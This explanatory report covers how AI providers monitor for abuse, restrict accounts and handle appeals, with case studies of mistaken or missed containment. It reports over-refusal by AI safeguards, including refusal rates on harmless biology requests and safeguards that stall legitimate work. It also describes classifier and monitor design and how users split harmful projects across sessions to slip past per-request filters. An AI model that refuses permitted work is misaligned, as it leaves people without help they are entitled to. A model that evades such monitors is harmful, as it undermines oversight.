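Companies that sell AI models monitor for abuse themselves and restrict far more accounts than any employer does. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

Like an employer, a provider has to choose between acting at once and waiting for a person to review the case. It has less information than an employer, because it usually doesn't know what its users' jobs are. Its customers also include employers, so if a security tester at a bank asks a model to write a working attack, the provider may block that request, restrict the tester's account or suspend the whole bank's access.

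### From a flagged prompt to a ban

Microsoft gives the fullest description of this process, for the OpenAI models it hosts on its Azure cloud. Classifiers check prompts and responses for harmful content and rate its severity. Microsoft then scores each customer's pattern of use, with higher scores if harmful content is frequent or severe, or if behaviour such as repeated jailbreak attempts suggests intent.

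By default, another AI model then reviews a sample of the flagged text. A Microsoft employee may review the text if the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend customers who do neither, and it may not offer the chance to explain if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

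Customers who don't want Microsoft's staff to read their confidential data can apply to opt out of human review. Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. In newer documentation, Microsoft adds that automated review can still lead to limits on these customers, and that it may ask them to turn human review back on to reduce the risk of further limits. A law firm that opts out to protect its clients therefore loses the human reviewers, who are the most likely to notice that the threats in its prompts are exhibits from a harassment case.

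Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that the company prompts or fine-tunes each one to detect a particular kind of violation, and that several can run during the same conversation. Anthropic warns users if it believes their prompts break its rules. For companies that build software on Claude, warnings depend on violations across the whole account, so a few abusive users can trigger a warning for a company whose other users did nothing wrong.

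OpenAI typically handles abuse by warning the user or blocking the response, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour. Its descriptions of human review differ. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an April statement on violence, says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context because software can miss intent. *Transparency & content moderation*, which OpenAI updated six days later and which covers all its rules, says only that staff "may review flagged content", so a restricted user can't assume that a person has reviewed the case.

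### Linking many accounts

Providers can see when seemingly unrelated accounts behave alike, which no single employer can. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. One group wrote social media comments in the voices of ordinary Americans, blaming data centres for higher electricity bills.

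Plenty of real Americans have the same complaint, and no single prompt asking for such a comment would have justified a ban. OpenAI relied on a combination of signals. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, hid their location with VPNs and posed as Americans from many backgrounds. They also asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about maintaining fake accounts on Facebook. OpenAI then found the comments on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake.

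OpenAI was cautious about claiming links. An X account that posted a cartoon from the other group had also shared images from an earlier Chinese campaign, but OpenAI judged this too little to prove a connection. However, outsiders can't read the prompts, and OpenAI had an interest in the case because some of the posts attacked data centres or the company itself.

### One request or the whole account

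A provider can delay or refuse a single request, or it can restrict the account, which also affects the user's later requests. A mistaken account restriction can stop a day's work that had nothing to do with the flagged prompt, whereas a mistaken refusal withholds only one answer.

The argument for acting on accounts is that a single request often doesn't show its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or a thief who has copied it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, adds that a user can split a harmful project into steps that are each allowed and spread them over several sessions and accounts. A filter that judges one request at a time would let every step through.

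OpenAI also concedes in the system card that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" when the same work can serve attack and defence. It is even less precise when the account belongs to a company that builds software on OpenAI's models. The software sends all its users' requests through that account, so OpenAI can't tell the users apart unless the company labels each request with a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one user.

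Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5, if a company's requests lack user identifiers and repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole company loses access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can first delay one user's responses while it runs extra checks, and it can block only that user when it is highly confident.

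Identifiers clearly help the other users, but OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier once it has blocked it. It may now impose these blocks for suspicious biology or chemistry activity. If it wrongly blocks a vaccine researcher, the obvious remedy is for the company that issued the identifier to issue a new one, but OpenAI asks companies to keep blocked users from returning under new accounts. OpenAI should need much stronger evidence for a restriction that nobody can reverse than for a seven-day one.

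### How OpenAI's cyber safeguards changed in 2026

OpenAI changed its treatment of suspected hacking several times during 2026. In February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that classifiers sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2, which still answered the user but was less capable at such work. At first, only a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a notice of the switch, so some developers may have blamed GPT-5.3-Codex for poor code that GPT-5.2 had written.

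Affected users could get the stronger model back by verifying their identity. OpenAI recognised that this wouldn't suit everyone and planned to apply most checks to individual requests instead of whole accounts.

With GPT-5.6, in mid-2026, OpenAI instead made users wait while it ran an additional automated check on flagged requests. It then either continued the response or told the user that it couldn't show the content. Users who didn't want to wait could choose a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI said it would never make this switch silently.

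Account-level checks remained, though, and a user who sent many risky requests could face the extra check on every request, including those unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI also warned that activity in Codex, its coding agent, might affect the same person's requests in ChatGPT. The checks had no fixed duration because new risky activity extended them. A tester who spent Monday probing the bank's website might therefore wait longer on Tuesday for help with an expenses claim. A later version of the article, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer describes these account-level checks, but OpenAI may still use them.

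GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical", the level above High. According to the system card, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower "safety reasoner" then checks whether a response falls into a prohibited category, and blocks it if so. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns in the model's internal activity while it writes. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the text pauses for a separate check and resumes if the check finds no harm. A false alarm from this monitoring only delays the response, provided the later check is correct.

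OpenAI can restrict an Astra user's account in steps. It may increase monitoring, block more kinds of request, invite the user to apply for verified access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend the account. For accounts it rates as higher risk, the model refuses most requests that could help both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the safeguards will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks that don't seem to involve security.

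OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the current rules for companies that build on its models, and covers every model rated High or Critical. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to these models, apparently for seven days, and a company that needs access back sooner can contact support. If the company sends safety identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. If it doesn't, OpenAI may cut off the entire organisation, which affects more people, yet the rules mention no human review or warning for that case.

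Companies whose agreements stop OpenAI from retaining their data can also have individual requests blocked, presumably because OpenAI has less history in which to find a pattern.

| Models | What happens to flagged activity | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026 | A weaker model answers | Mostly the account, until the user verifies their identity |
| GPT-5.6, mid-2026 | The response waits for an extra check | One request, or every request after heavy risky use |
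| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | A monitor blocks the response; riskier accounts get stricter refusals | One request or the account |
| High and Critical models for developers, late 2026 | OpenAI revokes access for about a week | One user if the company sends identifiers, otherwise possibly the whole company |

The restrictions generally became easier for users to notice, and more of them applied to a single response. But the old method remained. In November 2026, OpenAI still told approved security professionals that they might see a message that they had been switched to a weaker model.

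### Verified access for security professionals

A bank's security tester sets off these classifiers in the course of ordinary work. A better classifier wouldn't prevent these benign triggers, so OpenAI tries to find out beforehand who the person is.

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with identity checks. In May, the company added a specialised model, which it announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The programme now has two tiers: Daybreak Blue, for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Both tiers reduce refusals on some models, but neither removes every safeguard. Customers may use them only on systems they own or have permission to test.

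Standard safeguards can severely limit legitimate security work. According to the Astra system card, the model completed 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real) under the standard safeguards and 92% with Blue. For simulated attacks of the kind that companies order against themselves, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

Those figures don't describe what a Blue customer gets today. According to OpenAI's current help page, Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue unless the organisation also has approval for Red. A tester with Blue alone has to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna to get fewer refusals, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red.

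Verified access also makes a stolen account more valuable, because the model refuses fewer of the thief's requests. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to sign in with a physical security key, and gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. For organisations, access is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects. These precautions are sensible, but each adds a way to lose access. OpenAI has apologised for a verification fault that led it to remove some individuals' Blue access. Those people had to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

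### How often the providers' classifiers are wrong

OpenAI has said it expects its cyber safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic. A percentage would make that reassuring, but it still wouldn't be an error rate, because it would count both the attackers OpenAI meant to stop and the testers it affected by mistake.

The evaluation of Astra's misuse monitor is closer to real use because its examples include borderline cases from real traffic and conversations that OpenAI's investigators had found, along with synthetic prompts. But OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, so customers can't use a score on it to estimate how many ordinary requests the monitor will block. OpenAI likewise cautions that the error rates in its tests of the model's own answers don't represent average traffic.

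The system card gives results from an external test of Astra's safeguards by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, nearly five times GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 1%. These rates are for the model and its safeguards together, with evasive answers counted as refusals.

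Suppose that one biology request in a thousand is dangerous and that the same rates hold. By the precision formula:

(0.829 × 0.001) / (0.829 × 0.001 + 0.047 × 0.999) ≈ 1.7%

Fewer than 2% of refusals would then concern a dangerous request. That may be acceptable for refusals, since a vaccine researcher can rephrase the question and answering the rare dangerous request could do enormous harm, but it would be a very poor basis for banning accounts.

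Counting repeated refusals doesn't reliably distinguish attackers from legitimate users, because a researcher who studies toxins asks about them every day and can trigger as many refusals as a persistent attacker.

To publish a proper error rate, a provider would have to review a random sample of all its traffic, but Microsoft's reviewers look at text the system has already flagged.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

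Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many banned users appeal and how many of those appeals succeed. The first report, *Platform Security* (2025), covered the second half of 2024. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and a January 2026 edition added the two halves of 2025. The percentages in the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned bans | Appeals as a share of bans | Successful share of appeals |
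|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 4% at the start to about 11% at the end. It fell in 2025, then more than tripled in early 2026, when bans rose almost eightfold. The totals don't show why. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, reviewed appeals more generously, or started banning a different mix of users.

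The 11% isn't a false positive rate, which would require the number of all harmless accounts, most of which Anthropic never flagged.

The 11% covers only banned users who appealed, about one in 29, so it doesn't measure the share of all bans that were wrong. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, 42,000 bans would have been wrong, or 0.4%. If 11% of the users who didn't appeal were also innocent, the number would be about 1.2 million. Innocent people presumably have more reason to appeal than spammers do, which points towards the lower figure. But some will have given up or switched to another chatbot, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected other people's appeals.

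The totals also include bans for reasons other than misuse. Anthropic bans accounts created in countries where it doesn't offer Claude and accounts that break its terms of service. A student in an unsupported country who asks for help with algebra has broken a rule without harming anyone. Anthropic's two 2025 pages mention only its usage policy as grounds for a ban, while both 2026 editions add its terms and its regional restrictions. The later totals may therefore include kinds of ban that the earlier ones didn't. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million bans involved dangerous use.

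The appeal figures show a large number of mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about 230 bans a day. It received about 2,200 appeals a day, and spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 46 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Anthropic's support page warns that replies are taking longer than normal, and the wait matters nearly as much as the result to someone who needs Claude for work.

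### What an employer knows and a provider doesn't

When the bank's tester asks for attack code, the bank can look up the tester's job, check the list of planned tests and phone the tester's manager. The provider sees the request and may know the company's name, but it probably doesn't know whether the user works in security or in the mortgage department.

The provider knows more than the bank about activity at other companies. If the same unusual prompt arrives from 40 companies in one night, the provider can suspect a single attacker with 40 stolen accounts, while each company sees only one strange prompt from one employee.

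AI providers and their customers would make fewer mistakes if they shared what they knew, and some ways to do this already exist. Companies can route OpenAI's warnings about a safety identifier to their own investigators. On Azure, Microsoft can give a customer a list of users whose requests show a pattern of abuse, if the customer includes user information with each request. A SOC could link such a notice to the user's sign-in records and then phone the user.

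A notice based only on the prompt's wording adds little to the bank's own text filter. A notice that the prompt matches an attack on other companies is much better evidence, because the bank couldn't have known that from the text.

Employers also bear more of the cost of their own mistakes than providers do. An employer that locks out its own salesperson loses the sales, while a provider that cuts off a company loses some revenue and the company bears most of the damage. Suppose that a wrong suspension costs a provider $500 and its customer $20,000, and that a correct one prevents $5,000 of harm. By the break-even rule, the provider should act when the chance of abuse is above 9% if it counts only its own loss, or above about 80% if it counts the customer's loss too. Competition and contracts may narrow that gap, but a small customer can't do much to enforce a contract.

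### What each can borrow from the other

Employers could copy OpenAI's practice of pausing while another check runs. This would suit uploads, which are often either blocked or allowed immediately. Software could hold the accountant's spreadsheet for a few seconds while a slower, more accurate check scans it.

Verified access carries over to employers even better, because an employer already knows who its security testers are and could register them, the systems they may test and the dates of each test. The SOC would still record their jailbreak attempts, but software wouldn't lock them out. This exemption should come with OpenAI's precautions, particularly the physical key and the rule that access stays off until someone needs it, because a thief would otherwise target the exempt accounts first.

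Employers could also share appeal figures with their staff. A company with 3,000 employees might report that its software restricted 60 accounts last quarter, 12 people appealed and 5 of those appeals succeeded. Like Anthropic's figures, these wouldn't include every mistake, but they would be more convincing than an assurance that the system works.

Providers, in turn, should learn from the employer's phone call. Before cutting off an organisation, a provider could ring a security contact the customer had named in advance. Cutting off a model that a bank's fraud team depends on could easily do more damage than one tester's prompts. Where the danger is immediate, the provider could block the suspicious user or project first, then call before extending the block to the rest of the organisation. Microsoft does something close to this by usually letting customers explain before it suspends them,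 though an email can go unread over a weekend.

Customers also need to know why they were restricted. OpenAI says only that it "may" give details and reasons. A provider can't reveal its exact thresholds without helping attackers, but it could name the rule, the period and the user or project concerned. That would be enough for the bank to find its tester. When Anthropic pauses an organisation over unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can see the pause when they log in and click a button to request a review.

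Customers should be able to appeal a block quickly, however much they pay. In May 2026, Le (2026), who was using free start-up credits, complained in a Microsoft support forum about losing access to Azure's OpenAI models and refused to pay for a support request. A moderator later explained that the abuse detection system had imposed a temporary block and that there had been no outage. The block may have been correct, but customers shouldn't have to buy support or post in a public forum to learn that they've been blocked.

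### What doesn't carry over

At 63,000 bans a day, a provider can't phone every account holder, because even two-minute calls would take more than 2,000 hours of staff time daily. Many of the accounts may also have no real person behind them, or belong to someone who would lie. Calls make sense for organisations, where there are fewer cases and a wrong decision affects many people.

Employers shouldn't ban users as readily as AI providers do. OpenAI may disable all of a user's accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones, but the user can still go to a competitor. An employee who loses every work account can't do the job, and in many countries has legal rights that a chatbot's customer doesn't.

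The providers' detection rules don't transfer well either, because misuse is probably rarer among staff than among strangers who sign up online. With the same error rates as the invented company's filter, about 90% of a rule's flags would be correct if one account in 100 were abusive, but only about 15% would be correct if one employee in 5,000 were misusing the tools.

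## Cases of mistaken, late or missing containment

Six cases from 2025 and 2026 show how containment can go wrong in real use. In three, people who had apparently done nothing wrong lost access to their accounts. In the other three, somebody had a good warning, but the restriction came late, covered too little or apparently never came. Two cases involve people at work, and three involve customers of AI providers. The remaining case does not involve AI, but it shows automatic containment failing at many companies at once.

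### Warnings about the head of CISA

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), protects federal networks. Madhu Gottumukkala became its acting director in May 2025 and soon obtained special permission to use ChatGPT, which DHS blocked for most of its staff at the time. In January 2026, Politico reported that he had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version. According to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026), which summarises Politico's report, the documents weren't classified but were marked "for official use only". Security sensors raised several automatic warnings in the first week of August 2025 alone.

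None of these reports shows that software or a person stopped an upload. According to TechRepublic, the documents reached ChatGPT, and Senator Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them. The only response the reports describe is a review. Senior DHS officials, including the acting general counsel and the chief information officer, assessed the possible harm, and Gottumukkala went through the uploads with senior officials.

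The length of the delay is unclear because the dates conflict. MeriTalk's Hansen quotes CISA's statement that Gottumukkala had permission "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". CISA says the use ended in mid-July, before the August warnings. Both dates could be right if the sensors raised their warnings weeks after the uploads, but that would have been too late to stop them. If the uploads also happened in August, several warnings in one week suggest that the first didn't end the access, although a single session can trigger more than one.

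TechRepublic could not find out what the review concluded. Grassley asked for the review's findings, a list of the documents and any written limits on the permission. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the uploads did any damage or whether the permission covered them.

An employer can exempt a senior manager from its ban on ChatGPT without letting them upload restricted documents. Data loss prevention (DLP) software can usually recognise a standard marking and hold any file that carries it. An analyst then doesn't have to decide whether to lock out the head of the organisation.

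### The Microsoft Entra lockouts

In April 2025, Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in system, warned administrators at many organisations that their users' passwords had leaked. The same system can restrict accounts that show signs of AI misuse, though these warnings were not such signs. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes an administrator on Reddit who had about half a dozen blocked users with little in common. All of them used multi-factor authentication (a second check besides the password) and none had suspicious sign-ins, but the alert alone had raised their risk "from zero to high".

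Entra locked the accounts automatically. Another customer received an error code for a Conditional Access policy, which suggests that at least some companies had set rules that locked accounts in response to Microsoft's false alert. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) reports that the lockouts also affected people who sign in without a password, so a leaked password was an unlikely explanation.

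Administrators first blamed a new Microsoft program called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their systems just before the alerts. They thought the way it detected leaked passwords was faulty. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025), whose writer was among those locked out, shows that the audit log gave good reason to suspect the program. It had arrived at 05:00:42 UTC on Saturday 19 April and acted on the writer's account at 05:01.

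Microsoft gave customers a different explanation. On 18 April, it had discovered that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in without asking for their password again. The logs should have held only metadata about the tokens. Microsoft cancelled the exposed tokens to protect customers and "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. It said it had no indication that anyone had used the tokens without permission.

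The two explanations may be compatible. The audit log shows that the MACE program changed the date from which the author's refresh tokens were valid, which is one way to cancel older tokens. Administrators may therefore have identified the right program but misunderstood what it did. Microsoft's statement doesn't mention MACE, so this is only an inference.

The length of each lockout depended on how soon somebody noticed it and worked out what to do. Administrators could mark users as safe or reset their passwords, and the Office 365 article's author reset the password without help. But Microsoft's service health page showed no problem with Entra, and one customer heard that the cause was a regional outage, though nobody had reported one.

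Microsoft later told TechRadar that it had fixed the problem and notified every affected customer. It didn't say how many accounts or organisations the false alerts had affected. The date of the alerts is uncertain because Microsoft's statement gives it as 20 April, a day after the date in the audit log.

A limit on automatic lockouts within each company might not have helped. An administrator with six blocked users would have stayed below the limit of ten a day suggested earlier for the invented company, even as the same error affected many other organisations. Only Microsoft could see the whole pattern, so it would have needed its own limit. Requiring a second signal before a lockout would have spared the Reddit administrator's users, since he or she found no other sign of trouble.

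### Deleted databases at Opexus

Opexus provides software to more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. It employed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter as engineers, although both had pleaded guilty to hacking offences in 2015. According to a Bloomberg investigation carried by Claims Journal, *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation discovered their criminal records during a background check and warned Opexus's chief information security officer that they were insider threats.

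On 18 February 2025, Opexus fired both of them in an online meeting. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives approximate times for what followed.

| Time | What happened, according to the indictment |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus fires the brothers and disables Sohaib's Windows account and network connection |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects and tells Sohaib so |
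| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb blocks other users from a government database, then deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | Muneeb deletes a DHS database |
| 4:59 p.m. | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear system logs from SQL servers after deleting databases |
| 5:44 p.m. | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear all event and application logs from a Windows server |
| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
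| 6:22–6:28 p.m. | Muneeb copies about 1,805 government files from a work laptop to a USB drive |

Opexus therefore contained Sohaib immediately but left Muneeb connected for at least an hour. Muneeb deleted databases for 56 minutes, one every 35 seconds on average. If an analyst had taken ten minutes to review an alert, Muneeb would have deleted about 17 more, so the argument for automated containment applies here.

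The questions to the AI tool would have added little evidence. Muneeb had deleted at least two databases before the first question, and a dismissed engineer deleting a database is a much stronger signal than a question about logs. In CSO Online's *Fired employee sought AI help to hide deletion* (2026), the consultant Robert Enderle acknowledges that administrators have legitimate reasons to ask how to clear SQL logs. Musa Ishaq, an analyst at DTEX, which sells insider-threat software, argues that such a question becomes a warning when the same person is also running destructive commands. That is true, but the commands alone would have justified cutting off Muneeb's access. Opexus also may not have been able to see the questions. The court documents don't identify the tool, and CSO Online presumes it was a public chatbot.

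Disabling both accounts before the meeting would have been much simpler and worked better, since Opexus had decided to fire both brothers. The company conceded in CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins* that it had not handled the dismissals appropriately. It has since retrained its human resources staff to follow its procedures.

Bloomberg reports that the deletions disrupted two systems that agencies use to manage records and caused some permanent data loss. Several agencies said they had lost freedom-of-information requests filed over four days in February. It is unclear how many databases Muneeb deleted after asking the first AI question. In an early investigation, the security company Mandiant counted more than 30 deleted databases in total, while the indictment gives a figure of about 96.

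According to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. He had agreed to a statement of facts that included the AI questions, but CSO Online reported in May that he now disputed it and wanted the court to dismiss the charges. The department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* announced on 7 May that a jury had convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court first scheduled Sohaib's sentencing for 9 September. The department's case page lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but doesn't name the brother.

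### Belo's 15 hours without Claude

On 17 April 2026, Anthropic suspended Claude access for Belo, an Argentine financial technology company with more than 60 accounts. The trigger for the suspension is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that Belo received only an email about a usage policy violation, which did not specify the rule or the conduct. The email offered only a Google Form for appeals.

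Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained on X, and Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. In the meantime, about 60 employees lost the chatbot, their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Even if a company buys another chatbot within minutes, it can't quickly replace months of work saved in the old one.

The only explanation Tom's Hardware found was that the suspension was a false positive, probably from an automated system. It couldn't tell whether Anthropic would have restored the accounts as quickly without the bad publicity. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations*, a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, is more definite. It attributes the suspension to automated safeguards and treats the restored access as confirmation that they malfunctioned.

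The return of access doesn't prove that the signal was wrong. Anthropic could also have restored the company's access after finding that one employee had broken a rule and the other 59 hadn't. In that case the signal would have been right, but the suspension would still have been far too broad.

### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions

In June 2026, OpenAI suspended some users' accounts by mistake. It described the incident publicly only in a few lines on a status page, attributing the suspensions to "an issue". According to the page, the company investigated, found the cause, restored access and marked the problem as resolved.

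OpenAI was still sorting out subscriptions and credits after suspended users could sign in again, which suggests that the suspensions had also changed their billing. An employer could have a similar problem if disabling an account automatically cancels a software licence or removes someone from a project, so estimates of how long a lockout takes to reverse should include the time needed to repair those changes.

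The notice doesn't say how many users were suspended, for how long or why. An abuse detector may have wrongly flagged the accounts, or a fault in an unrelated system may have suspended them. So the case shows that a provider can wrongly suspend a group of customers, but it isn't evidence of how accurate OpenAI's abuse monitoring is.

### The Tumbler Ridge attacker's banned account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The company confirmed this to Canadian media, as reported in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026), and in a letter to the Canadian government from its vice-president for global policy (O'Leary, 2026).

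According to O'Leary, an automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, describes the flagged conversations as containing scenarios of gun violence. The reviewers found that the user had broken the rules, which led to the ban, but OpenAI decided that it had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral to the police.

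Some staff reportedly disagreed. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that employees discussed going to the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the authorities. Edelson is a law firm publicly pressing OpenAI for answers, so it isn't a neutral source, but its account agrees with the Journal's on the main point.

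The ban didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. O'Leary writes that OpenAI discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public, despite having a system to catch banned users who return. OpenAI then shared the second account with the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* confirms that the company first contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about the case after the shooting.

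By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had relaxed its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to see a possible imminent risk, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary writes that the company would have referred the account banned in June under these criteria. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users, review its automated thresholds periodically and direct users in distress to local help.

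OpenAI had been revising the criteria for several months when O'Leary wrote the letter, so some of that work probably preceded the shooting. O'Leary doesn't mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review would be worth doing whenever a provider or employer changes its rules for escalating cases, because earlier reviewers have already narrowed the cases to a manageable number.

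A lower threshold can also cause harm. Edelson quotes OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turn up unannounced. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users at the time, so a rule that referred one user in 100,000 would send the police about 8,000 names. If ten of those people were planning an attack, the other 7,990 would face police attention needlessly. The referrals could still be worthwhile under the break-even rule, but officers would need enough time to tell the ten from the rest.

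The published evidence does not show whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. That depends on what the conversations contained, what the police already knew and what they could legally have done. It is also unclear what the attacker used the second account for. CIPPIC refers to "various accounts" after the ban, but O'Leary mentions only one.

### How the failures differ

The table compares whether the original warning was right with what happened afterwards.

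| Case | Was the warning right? | Main failure | Time until correction or containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Apparently | No sign that anyone stopped the uploads | Unknown |
| Entra | No | One false signal locked accounts at many organisations | Varied with each administrator |
| Opexus | Yes | The company cut off one brother and left the other connected | At least an hour |
| Belo | Apparently not, or only for some accounts | A whole company lost access without a useful explanation | 15 hours |
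| OpenAI's suspensions | No, if there was a warning at all | Harmless users lost their accounts | Not published |
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes, in hindsight | The ban covered one account, and the police heard nothing | More than seven months before OpenAI contacted the police |

CISA, Opexus and, in the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI failed in deciding how to respond to warning signs. Sensors had flagged the uploads, a federal agency had warned Opexus about the brothers, and about a dozen people had reportedly read the attacker's conversations. A more sensitive detector would probably not have helped, and an employer that spends its whole budget on detection could repeat all three failures.

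Human review didn't guarantee a good result either. People at OpenAI considered the attacker's account and chose not to refer it, and people at Opexus planned the dismissals. But human review would have helped in the Entra case, where an administrator could see within minutes that the blocked users had nothing suspicious in their records.

Opexus and OpenAI both restricted an account but left another means of access open. A company that blocks someone's access to a chatbot because of a serious threat still has to consider the person's other accounts, their building access and their colleagues' safety. But the lockouts at Belo and across Entra affected far more people than the evidence justified.

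The people locked out also had trouble finding out why. Belo's email didn't name the rule, Microsoft's health page showed no problem, and OpenAI referred only to an issue. A customer who doesn't know that the provider has made a general error may suspect a real break-in and spend the morning resetting passwords and searching for an intruder instead of waiting for the repair.

### Why publicised failures don't give an error rate

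All six cases became public because something went wrong and someone had a reason to talk about it. Officials spoke to Politico, Molina posted on X, administrators compared experiences on Reddit, prosecutors charged the Akhters, and a mass shooting drew attention to an old ban. Correct restrictions and most mistaken ones stay private. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans in the six months that included Belo's suspension, and very few of those can have made the news.

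Readers can't judge how precise a system is by counting news stories about its mistakes. Suppose one company's software imposes 10,100 restrictions in a year, of which 100 are wrong, so its precision is 99%. Another company's software imposes 200, of which 100 are wrong, so its precision is 50%. If journalists report three of every 100 wrong restrictions and none of the correct ones, there will be three stories about each company.

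Incident databases have the same problem. The OECD classifies Belo's suspension as an incident because a malfunction led to harm. By that reasoning a correct suspension wouldn't qualify, so counting database entries can't show what share of restrictions are wrong. Several articles about Belo also repeat the same post by Molina, so they aren't independent evidence.

Missed attacks are just as hard to count. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the June 2025 conversations look like an obvious warning. To judge OpenAI's threshold, outsiders would need to know how many other users had similar conversations and never harmed anyone, and O'Leary's letter doesn't include that number. The threshold was plainly too high if there were five such users, but the decision is much easier to understand if there were 50,000, even though the outcome was terrible.

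An employer can still use these cases to design tests. It could mark a harmless document as restricted and upload it from an executive's exempt account to see whether anything blocks the upload. It could also disable two test accounts, as if it had just dismissed their owners, and check whether a laptop that was already connected can still reach a database.
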